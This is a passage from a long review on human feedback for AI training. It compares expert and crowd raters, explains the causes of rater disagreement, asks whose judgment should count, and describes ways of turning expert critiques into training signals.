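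Showing that a panel's scores are valid requires comparing them with something outside the panel. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence from measurement theory, including convergent validity (scores correlate with other measures of the same quality) and predictive validity (scores predict something that matters). SummEval's crowd scores fail on convergent validity when compared with either the experts' scores or the AI grader's. This doesn't prove the experts right, since experts and a language model could share preferences. Narayanan concludes only that the panels are not interchangeable, and warns against taking the result as evidence that crowdworkers lack skill.

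### Professional translators and crowds

Translation shows more clearly what expertise adds. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new judgments of texts from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They studied English to German and Chinese to English, with ten translations of every text in each. Two or three of the ten were by people, and the rest were by machines.

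In the most detailed method, professional translators highlighted each error, up to five per sentence, and labeled its type and severity. The penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, and 25 for a sentence too garbled to analyze, but only 0.1 for a minor punctuation slip. A second group of professionals and a crowd scored the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The competition also had official ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

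Ten systems make 45 pairs. The table shows how many pairs each method put in the same order as the detailed error marking, based on the rankings that Freitag and colleagues published. Random guessing would match the error marking on about half the pairs.

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |
| Crowd, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
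| Official ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

Professionals ranked systems almost identically whether they marked errors or picked a number, so marking errors added little to the rankings. It mattered more for single sentences, where scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

The crowd did nearly as well as the professionals on German and little better than chance on Chinese. Noise may explain part of the Chinese result, because each sentence got one crowd rating but three professional ones, and the crowd's averages for eight of the ten systems fell within 0.12 points of each other. But noise can't explain why the crowd ranked one of the human translations so low. The professionals placed both human translations at least 0.26 points above the best machine on the same scale, while the crowd put that one seventh, and it came last of nine in the official crowd ratings.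 The official raters were also at a disadvantage because they compared each Chinese translation with another person's translation and never used the original text.

Although the official German ratings came from a mix of researchers and translators, they matched the error marking less well than the crowd's ratings did. The researchers and translators rated fewer than half the sentences, and not the same ones for each system. A poor design can waste raters' expertise, as Riley and colleagues' work on assigning raters would suggest.

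One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing human translation. The professionals ranked it third with both methods, the crowd ranked it fifth, and the official raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think untrained raters favor literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. A translator who must highlight an error before taking off points can't penalize a sentence just for being unusual.

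### Same ranking, different labels

Two panels can also agree on which systems are best while disagreeing about many individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' judgments of chatbot answers from two datasets, MultiPref and MT-Bench. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' changed the majority label on 24% of items in one dataset and 31% in the other. On items where neither panel needed a tie-breaking rule, the two panels preferred opposite answers about 9% of the time. Both panels still ranked the models in the same order.

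A developer choosing between finished models could therefore have used either panel. The choice would have mattered for training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons. Three AI graders agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts', the reverse of what Narayanan found on summaries.

### Where crowds match experts

The case for crowds goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. They collected ten answers for each item, 21,690 in all, for \$25.82.

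In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed six emotions, and how positive or negative each headline was overall. A single worker was a worse judge than a single expert, but the average of four workers' ratings matched the other experts' ratings as well as one expert's did. The number of workers needed depended on the emotion. Two were enough for anger, sadness and disgust, while surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

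The workers did best on the easiest questions. When they were asked whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country, the majority answer matched the expert label on all but one of 177 examples. The exception was an error in the expert label, which identified "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. Nine of ten workers correctly identified him as a head of state.

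Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to learn easily, and allowed only multiple-choice or numeric answers. They also simplified one task, which originally asked how two events in a text related in time and offered fourteen possible answers. Experts agreed on 77% of cases in that version. The crowdworkers chose only between "before" and "after", on pairs where the expert answer was one of those two, and reached 94% accuracy. These results support using crowds for simple questions, but they don't show that a crowd can replace experts on the original task.

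Simpler questions may also have helped crowdworkers agree in a recent study of hate speech. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in German TikTok comments. In a pilot, ten crowdworkers judged only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreed at a kappa of only 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. The second round also used new workers, after a test that removed two of the eight, so the new questions may not explain all of the improvement.

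An expert then answered the same two questions about 120 of the comments, without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, including 96% of the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous and 72% of the 39 where it had split. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47. One would expect this if the crowdworkers' mistakes were partly independent and the expert was closer to the view they shared. But the study used only one expert, so it can't show how far another expert would have agreed.

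Eleven of the 14 disagreements between the expert and the majority were on comments that had split the crowd. A developer who sent only those comments to an expert would have caught most of these disagreements with a third of the expert's work. This works for comments like these because the relevant knowledge is widespread, but it would miss misleading questions such as the ibuprofen question.

### One dataset, four kinds of labeler

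Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model as annotators of German restaurant reviews. Each group labeled the same 1,000 sentences, and the researchers trained models on each set of labels. They tested these models on 924 other sentences that two experts had labeled.

In the simpler task, labelers identified the topics a sentence covered, such as food or service, and whether the opinion of each was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. The table gives the agreement among labelers and the score of one model, a version of Llama, trained on their labels. Both measures run from 0 to 100 and account for missing and mistaken labels.

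| Labels from | Agreement, simpler task | Model score, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Model score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 85.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | 86.4 | – | 71.5 |

It hardly mattered who supplied the labels on the simpler task, but on the harder one the crowd's labels gave the lowest score with every model tested. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several. Voting helps less with mistakes like these, because three people who mark three different stretches of text produce no majority. The crowd's and students' datasets ended up with noticeably fewer labels.

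Agreement between labelers was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. The language model's five runs agreed almost perfectly, but models trained on its labels were no better on the simpler task. The students' agreement on that task was low largely because two of them misread the guidelines and marked every unmentioned topic as neutral. Each sentence had three student labelers, so the other two could usually outvote the mistake, and models trained on the students' labels did as well as those trained on the crowd's.

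The expert's lead is harder to interpret. This expert, a doctoral student, corrected an existing set of labels that the student had helped to make, changing or deleting only 102. The student might have done less well labeling from scratch. The test labels also came from experts, so models trained on an expert's labels may have benefited from shared conventions about, for example, where a phrase ends.

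### What causes the gaps?

SummEval shows how much the procedure can affect agreement. After the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts then reviewed scores that were more than two points from a colleague's, and they could see the other experts' scores. Their alpha rose to 0.71, but the crowdworkers had no second round.

Conformity may explain part of this rise, as with the discussions among Stiennon and colleagues. It can't explain all of it, because the AI grader was never given the experts' scores and its scores still correlated with theirs at 0.55. But nobody knows how the crowdworkers would have done with the same chance to reconsider.

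Experts may also spend more time on each judgment. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), 35 professional translators and 82 less specialized raters learned the same method for judging translations from the same materials. The professionals typically spent 14 minutes on each passage, and the others spent 5. If the professionals judge better, the extra time could be the reason. The extra time could also be a result of their expertise, since someone who notices more problems has more to mark.

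People who call themselves experts do not always judge better than others. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, and other crowdworkers got 69.0%. Students recruited locally got 80.8%.

Experts and laypeople may also look for different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by human writers with AI imitations. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI wrote better. The experts also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026)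 found that the gap between such groups' judgments of writing quality shrank from 39 percentage points to 7 once developers had trained the AI on the author's books, possibly because this removed the clichés that had put the experts off.

The table lists what each comparison held constant and what else changed along with expertise.

| Comparison | Held constant | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues, experts and crowd | Summaries, instructions, scale | Experts revised their scores after seeing one another's |
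| Freitag and colleagues, professionals and crowd on the 0–6 scale | Translations, scale | Three ratings per sentence against one |
| Hakimi and colleagues, expert and crowd | Comments, questions | One expert against a majority vote |
| Donhauser and colleagues, expert and crowd | Sentences, labeling scheme | The expert corrected existing labels |
| *Beyond Prompts*, professionals and other raters | Method, training materials | Professionals took nearly three times as long and passed an extra selection test |

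Freitag and colleagues' comparison on the 0–6 scale comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise, and it found a large effect for Chinese and a small one for German. The comparison between their two professional panels comes closest to isolating the effect of format, though the panels had different members. SummEval can't isolate either effect. A stricter experiment would keep the same people and change one thing at a time, such as their tools or the time they have.

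### When is a crowd enough?

Crowds do well when ordinary knowledge is enough to spot a mistake. Most adults can tell a head of state from a company president, but a reader who knows little about translation may mistake a correct paraphrase for an error. Crowds also do better when they choose from a few fixed answers, and when someone has broken a vague judgment into plain questions. Crowdworkers struggled to mark the right words in a restaurant review, even though the task needs no special knowledge.

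Crowdworkers also judge better when the outputs differ widely. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings of translation used older and weaker systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. Even if crowd labels rank a handful of chatbots correctly, they may be wrong too often to train on.

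A developer can test a crowd before relying on it. The first test, which needs no experts, is to include some systems that clearly differ in quality and check whether the crowd's scores separate them. SummEval's crowd scores would have failed this test. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since raters who just liked long answers would also separate a wordy system from a brief one. The next step is to have experts label a small sample and compare their labels with the crowd's, looking closely at the items on which the crowd was unanimous.

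The same sample can then improve the crowd's labels. Snow and colleagues used expert answers to estimate each worker's error rates and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on one task and 3 on another.

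## What does disagreement mean, and whose judgment should count?

Weighting crowdworkers by how often they agree with an expert treats every disagreement as a mistake. That is reasonable when the question is whether "president" means a head of state. But when the question is whether a joke is offensive, or how cautious a chatbot should be with a depressed user, a rater who disagrees with the expert may have been careless or may have different values. Developers need to know which, because correcting for carelessness can remove opinions they meant to collect.

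### Four reasons raters disagree

Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot's frank answer about recreational drugs is harmful, and four say it is. Some of the four may have misread the answer. Some raters may have taken "harmful" to mean physically dangerous while others took it to mean improper. Some may have had no opinion and picked an option because the form required one. Or all ten may have read carefully, understood the question the same way, and disagreed about whether adults should be able to get this information from a chatbot.

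The split is six to four in every case, but the best use of the next dollar depends on the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | What more raters add | What longer questioning of a few adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A rater fails easy check questions | Independent mistakes average out | It catches mistakes, but usually costs more than another vote |
| Ambiguous item | Raters are consistent but explain the question differently | A more precise measure of a muddle | It reveals the different readings, so the developer can rewrite the question |
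| No settled opinion | The same rater's answer changes with the day or the wording | An average reaction to one wording | It gives people time to form an opinion, or shows that they have none |
| Difference of values | Raters are consistent and read the question the same way | An estimate of how many people hold each view | It brings out reasons, but not how common each view is |

One round of ratings can't separate these causes, however large it is. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes the collection from which Pandita and colleagues drew their chatbot conversations. Large and deliberately varied groups of raters gave more than 2.5 million safety ratings to its 1,340 conversations. The paper still lists distinguishing sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design as future work.

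### Answers without an opinion behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when raters judge AI outputs, especially on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. The paper recommends that developers check whether ratings reflect stable preferences before deciding how to combine them.

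A developer can check whether a rater has a stable preference by repeating an item weeks later, rewording it, swapping the order of two answers, or asking about a different item that raises the same issue. If the rater's scores for an identical item vary widely, there was probably no preference to measure. If the score changes with the wording, the rater probably formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out.

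Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies, often on controversial subjects. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Both used 100-point scales. The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

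They then examined 44 of these reversals, in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were the same. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved content like this, on which nobody could plausibly have a strong preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have switched between two reasonable standards. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and that reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like slips, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

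These are shares of the reversals, not of all ratings, and the researchers had to guess what the raters were thinking to sort the reversals. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 may just have stopped paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

Wording also had large effects. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

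The most widely quoted result concerns majority votes. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five, and they report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on only 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11%, compared with panels drawn from everyone. Panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11, so the 18.6% appears to add the two together.

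The excluded raters also may not have been unreliable. The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, whereas the PRISM test compares two answers to the same question. A person who considers some privacy requests harmless and others terrible will therefore look less consistent than someone who condemns them all. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Some of the others may have been more permissive or drawn finer distinctions, and removing them would discard a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

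Repeating questions is still cheap compared with training on empty answers. The researchers estimate that showing raters 5% of their items a second time would add \$250 to a \$5,000 project, though each rater would need at least 15 to 20 repeats to measure that rater's consistency reliably. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't screen for inconsistency in advance.

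Repeating questions doesn't detect ambiguity, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting will both answer consistently. The researchers suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the question. These interviews can reveal a problem that would stay hidden in thousands of extra ratings.

### Experts disagree too

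Expertise and time don't guarantee agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The guidelines told them to read both reports in full and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Any two of the three experts who judged each pair agreed 71% of the time (kappa 0.43), about the same as the non-specialist labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. Agreement was higher on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (kappa 0.35).

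The experts disagreed partly because the choices were close. The researchers kept only the best two reports for each question, because a model learns less from easy choices. The experts were also qualified readers of reports, but not necessarily specialists in each subject. A model trained on these labels can exceed the 71% that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling, because the labels are majority votes, and a model can agree with a majority more often than two individual experts agree with each other.

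Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, and its percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

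The experts' own accounts of their standards didn't help much either. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, sometimes adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background. For seven of the nine experts, adding the criteria made the imitation worse. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or they may have described standards they worked out after scoring. The method used to adjust the model may also have made poor use of the criteria.

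*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) documents a disagreement that unstable opinions and close calls can't explain. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm, from 1 to 5. Beforehand they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing together. Even so, only 9% to 30% of the variation in single ratings, depending on the quality, reflected real differences between responses. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 40% is poor. The psychiatrists differed most over responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD.

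The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the chatbot was clear about its own limits. One of them, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Expert A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A rated 4.

Interviews explained the pattern. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom else they might consult. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. Both applied their standards consistently. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard, and asking a hundred more psychiatrists would only show how common each standard is.

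The researchers chose only three psychiatrists, partly for their different approaches, so the ratings can't show how divided the profession is. How much the disagreement matters also depends on what the ratings are for. A psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 will mostly express no preference when a developer wants to know which of two responses is better. If the developer is deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release, the result could depend on which psychiatrist rates it.

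Other clinicians have agreed much more closely. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six licensed clinicians to judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation with a detailed 30-item form, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.77. In an earlier trial, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians using an earlier version of the same safety test gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. With the new form, about 83% of pairs of ratings matched. The conversations, raters and rating categories had also changed, so the form may not explain all of the improvement.

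The form's rules already settled some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI is rated "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm, so clinicians who privately sided with A could give the same rating as those who sided with C. All six worked for the company that built the test, and they received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Their agreement shows that they could apply the company's standard reliably, but not that other clinicians would choose it. The company did draw on clinical guidelines and public comments when writing the standard. Even with the form, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

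Clinicians who tested chatbots for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers conversations with adolescents, concluded in their practice sessions that clinical safety can be quite subjective. They too found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether such disagreement is a defect depends on why the developer asked for the ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can hold authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

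Coyne doesn't say how many raters each role needs, but each implies an answer.

| Role | Who should rate | How many | What high agreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | A few well-trained people, or more if the workload requires it | The raters have learned the same standard |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Enough to cancel out independent mistakes | The raters are probably right, unless they share an error |
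| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | Enough to estimate how opinion divides | The community happens to agree |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Enough to include the groups that the decision affects | The decision is popular, though a close vote can be just as legitimate |

In Coyne's main example of raters who extend the designers' judgment, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues favored applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic came closer to collecting evidence in its 2022 project, because it let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement. An example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups' opinions decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

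If raters act as an extension of the designers, a rater who often disagrees with the designers is doing the job badly, and the designers can overrule or replace that person. Overruling or replacing a representative of the public for disagreeing would defeat the purpose of having one. For this reason, Coyne argues that nobody can consistently be both an extension of the designers and an independent authority. It is easier for a judgment to serve as evidence and also have authority. A jury's verdict, for instance, carries weight both because twelve people heard the evidence and because the court selected them at random.

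The right role for overseers depends on the question. To check whether a chatbot has stated a drug dosage correctly, the developer needs evidence from people who know about drugs. Whether the chatbot's tone is cheerful or neutral is largely the developer's own choice. Whether song lyrics are offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the developer should record that, say, 40% of people object, rather than just label the lyrics "inoffensive". Coyne would give the public the authority to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a factual question, but whether a chatbot should answer it is a separate decision that affects public debate.

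A single instruction to rate "harmfulness" mixes these questions. Some raters will try to guess the company's policy, some will report their own opinion, and others will predict what most people would say. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains low agreement in RLHF projects, and recommends a separate process for each quality. Developers can make the rater's role clear by asking, for example, "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Separate processes cost more, and the developer must still decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

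The idea of authority is the most open to challenge, because the developer picks the raters, writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then agree not to interfere with them. A developer could give a representative group of raters the same independence, but it would have to accept decisions it dislikes. If it claims to follow the public or the experts while keeping the final say, it is doing what philosophers call "agency laundering", which means shifting responsibility for harm onto people who never had real control.

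### The case for broad samples

A small group of raters meant to represent a population will often leave people out. A random sample of 40 people has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. A sample of 1,500 would include about 75 members of that group. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from a range of countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. It also links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can see who disagrees with whom. However, its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, which limits whose views the sample can represent.

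Large samples don't protect minorities if the developer takes a majority vote. Suppose a reply offends everyone in a group that makes up 20% of the population and nobody else. A random panel of five will vote that the reply is offensive about 6% of the time. With 25 raters, the chance falls below 0.1%. Adding raters makes the label reflect the majority's view more accurately, so it will almost certainly leave out the minority's objection. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the individual ratings and decide how much weight to give a strong objection from a small group.

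Deciding which groups a sample should represent is harder. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed ratings of hateful, toxic and offensive posts from four datasets. In the first two it examined, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individual raters and posts. The wording of the posts mattered more, and some traits had an effect in combination with it. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. The patterns varied a lot between datasets. PluriHarms also found that raters' education and their experience of toxic content helped to explain disagreement, partly in combination with the prompt's content.

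Filling quotas by age and gender may therefore miss the differences that matter for a particular question, and two people with the same profile can have opposite views. This is a reason to recruit more individuals and to be careful about treating any of them as speaking for a group. How many are needed is still uncertain, and DICES leaves that question for later work.

The main weakness of broad samples, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM itself, is that they don't show what people would think after hearing the arguments. A census-matched sample of people who have never thought about a question accurately represents only their first reactions, and a survey with fixed options gives them no chance to say that the developer has asked the wrong question.

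### The case for small panels that deliberate

A citizens' assembly tries to solve this problem by selecting people at random to hear evidence, question specialists and discuss an issue at length before making recommendations. An assembly on AI would provide deep feedback in terms of time and interaction, though its participants would need no special expertise. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) supports deliberation in AI projects more generally, on the grounds that well-moderated discussion may lead people with very different values to an "overlapping consensus", a set of decisions that all of them can reasonably accept. A vote can select such a compromise only if it is already on the ballot.

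Panels can also give priority to people who would be outnumbered in a proportional sample. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), the STELA project held deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the US to write rules for chatbots. This approach could let a group that rarely wins a general vote help decide what the rules should cover.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked the public to help write a constitution, a list of principles that guides a model's training. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), participants submitted guidelines and voted on them. The researchers then selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on those principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on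 Anthropic's own constitution. Involving the public therefore didn't make the model worse, at least on the tests the researchers chose.

Participants in the project voted on statements and didn't deliberate face to face, although it is often mentioned alongside citizens' assemblies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the project's principles came from what most participants supported, so they can neglect minority views just as a majority vote on individual answers can. The researchers also had some influence over what the public's principles meant, because they edited them. One advantage is that people voted on general rules, which outsiders can read and challenge more easily than thousands of separate ratings.

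Deliberation has problems that a survey avoids. Confident speakers can dominate, moderators can steer the discussion, and people may give in to end an argument. After several days on an issue, a panel also no longer resembles the public, because most people haven't spent that time on it. Defenders of deliberation can answer that this is the purpose, since citizens would want a decision to rest on considered opinions. But this is convincing only if a second panel, with other members and moderators, would reach similar conclusions. Running several panels in parallel would test this, but would use up some of the savings from keeping each one small.

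The two methods can be combined. A panel can discuss an issue and propose rules, and a large sample can then vote on them. This would show whether the panel's compromise appeals to people who didn't take part in the discussion. A broad survey can also come first, to identify the questions that divide people enough to justify a panel.

### When experts impose their own values

The strongest objection to relying on a small group of experts is that their values shape the system everyone uses. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists rated chatbot responses on qualities such as being clear about their limits. If a response had needed a score of at least 3 on that quality to pass, every response would have passed with Expert A as the only rater, while at least 92% would have failed with only Expert C. Users would see a more or less cautious chatbot and have no way of knowing that it reflected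 one psychiatrist's philosophy. The researchers add that the psychiatrists' ratings partly reflected their views on whether people should use AI for mental health support at all.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts expert-led and democratic ways of choosing an AI system's norms, and cites the worry that a narrow process will favor particular groups. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise describes public involvement as a way to show that a constitution reflects more than the judgment of a small engineering team.

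Replacing the experts with a crowd doesn't remove the problem, because the developer still chooses the crowd and writes its instructions. InstructGPT's 40 contractors had no better claim to speak for the public than 40 psychiatrists would. Coyne notes that an advantage of openly leaving a decision with the company is that it's clear who is responsible if the model causes harm.

The complaint is also much weaker on matters of fact. A pharmacist who says that ibuprofen can weaken a blood pressure drug is stating a fact, not imposing a value, and a public vote wouldn't change it. The developer makes a value judgment when it decides how large a risk must be before the chatbot mentions it, or whether the chatbot should withhold an answer from an adult who wants to take the risk. Experts can predict the consequences of each policy, but their training gives them no special right to choose the policy.

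*Chain of Alignment* (2024) builds on this division of labor. Members of the US public set broad objectives through online group dialogues, and experts contribute their knowledge of how to meet them. In practice, the two roles are rarely this separate, because experts make further value judgments when they turn a broad objective into specific rules. But some disputes would be easy to divide this way. A representative panel could decide whether chatbots must remind distressed users that they are talking to an AI. Psychiatrists A and C could then check whether a given response does so, and on that question they would probably agree.

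## What can an expert convey beyond a score?

A rule such as "remind distressed users that they are talking to an AI" is a kind of feedback, and it applies to far more cases than a rating does. A developer couldn't learn what was missing from the chatbot's responses from Psychiatrist C's low scores, but could from an interview. Because experts' time is scarce, developers want to capture explanations like C's. But reinforcement learning requires a number for every output, so someone or something has to turn the expert's words into scores.

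### From words to a training signal

The pharmacist who objected to the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen could express her objection in at least five ways.

| Format | What the pharmacist supplies | How a developer can train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A corrected version of the answer | Train the model to imitate the correction, or teach a reward model that the correction beats the original |
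| Marked passage | A highlight on "perfectly safe", labeled as a dangerous error | Penalize that sentence and leave the rest of the answer alone |
| Critique | An explanation of the interaction and of who is most at risk | Have a language model revise the answer, or train an AI grader to write similar critiques before it scores |
| Rubric | A list of points that a good answer must cover | Have an AI grader check every new answer against the list |
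| Principle | "Mention drug interactions before giving a dose" | Have a language model write examples and comparisons that follow the principle |

An edit or a marked passage corrects one answer. A critique also concerns one answer, but a grader trained on thousands of critiques can learn standards that apply to new ones. A rubric applies to every answer the model gives to a particular question, and a principle can apply to any conversation about a topic, such as medicines. Feedback that applies more broadly depends more on an AI model to interpret it, and a misreading affects more answers.

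### Ratings and choices can conflict

Even the simple formats don't all record the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single responses from a small chatbot from 1 to 7. Separately, they had people choose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. A pair of ratings implies a choice, since a response rated 5 should beat one rated 4. The implied and actual choices differed on about 59% of 500 pairs.

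That figure is less alarming than it looks, because in 45% of all pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs. But among the pairs where both produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time, compared with half the time for coin flips.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. One person's choice matched the majority choice of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The conflicts also mainly involved pairs of similar quality. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for ignoring the instructions.

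The evaluation format still affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings of answers and another on its choices between answers. For each new question, a chatbot wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges then evaluated the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the chatbot's win rate by 11 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5. When the judges rated each answer separately, the gains were 4 points with the model trained on choices and 5 with the one trained on ratings. A developer who both trains and tests with choices may therefore overestimate the improvement.

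### Training a grader on critiques

Ratings and choices are both shallow. The most direct test of what a written critique adds comes from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They studied tasks on which an expert can judge an output well but can't judge the hundred thousand or so that reinforcement learning produces. A weaker AI grader stands in for the expert during training, and the expert's critiques keep correcting the grader:

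1. Train the model against the grader's scores.
2. Have the expert assess a small sample of outputs at intervals, and stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect fresh critiques of the outputs the model now produces.
4. Update the grader with those critiques and return to step 1.

Step 2 guards against over-optimization, which the researchers found hard to reverse. Step 3 matters because training changes the model's outputs, so critiques of its early work are a poor guide to its later habits. The researchers checked this by restarting training from the beginning with graders saved from different rounds. Training reached the best achievable result with graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's work.

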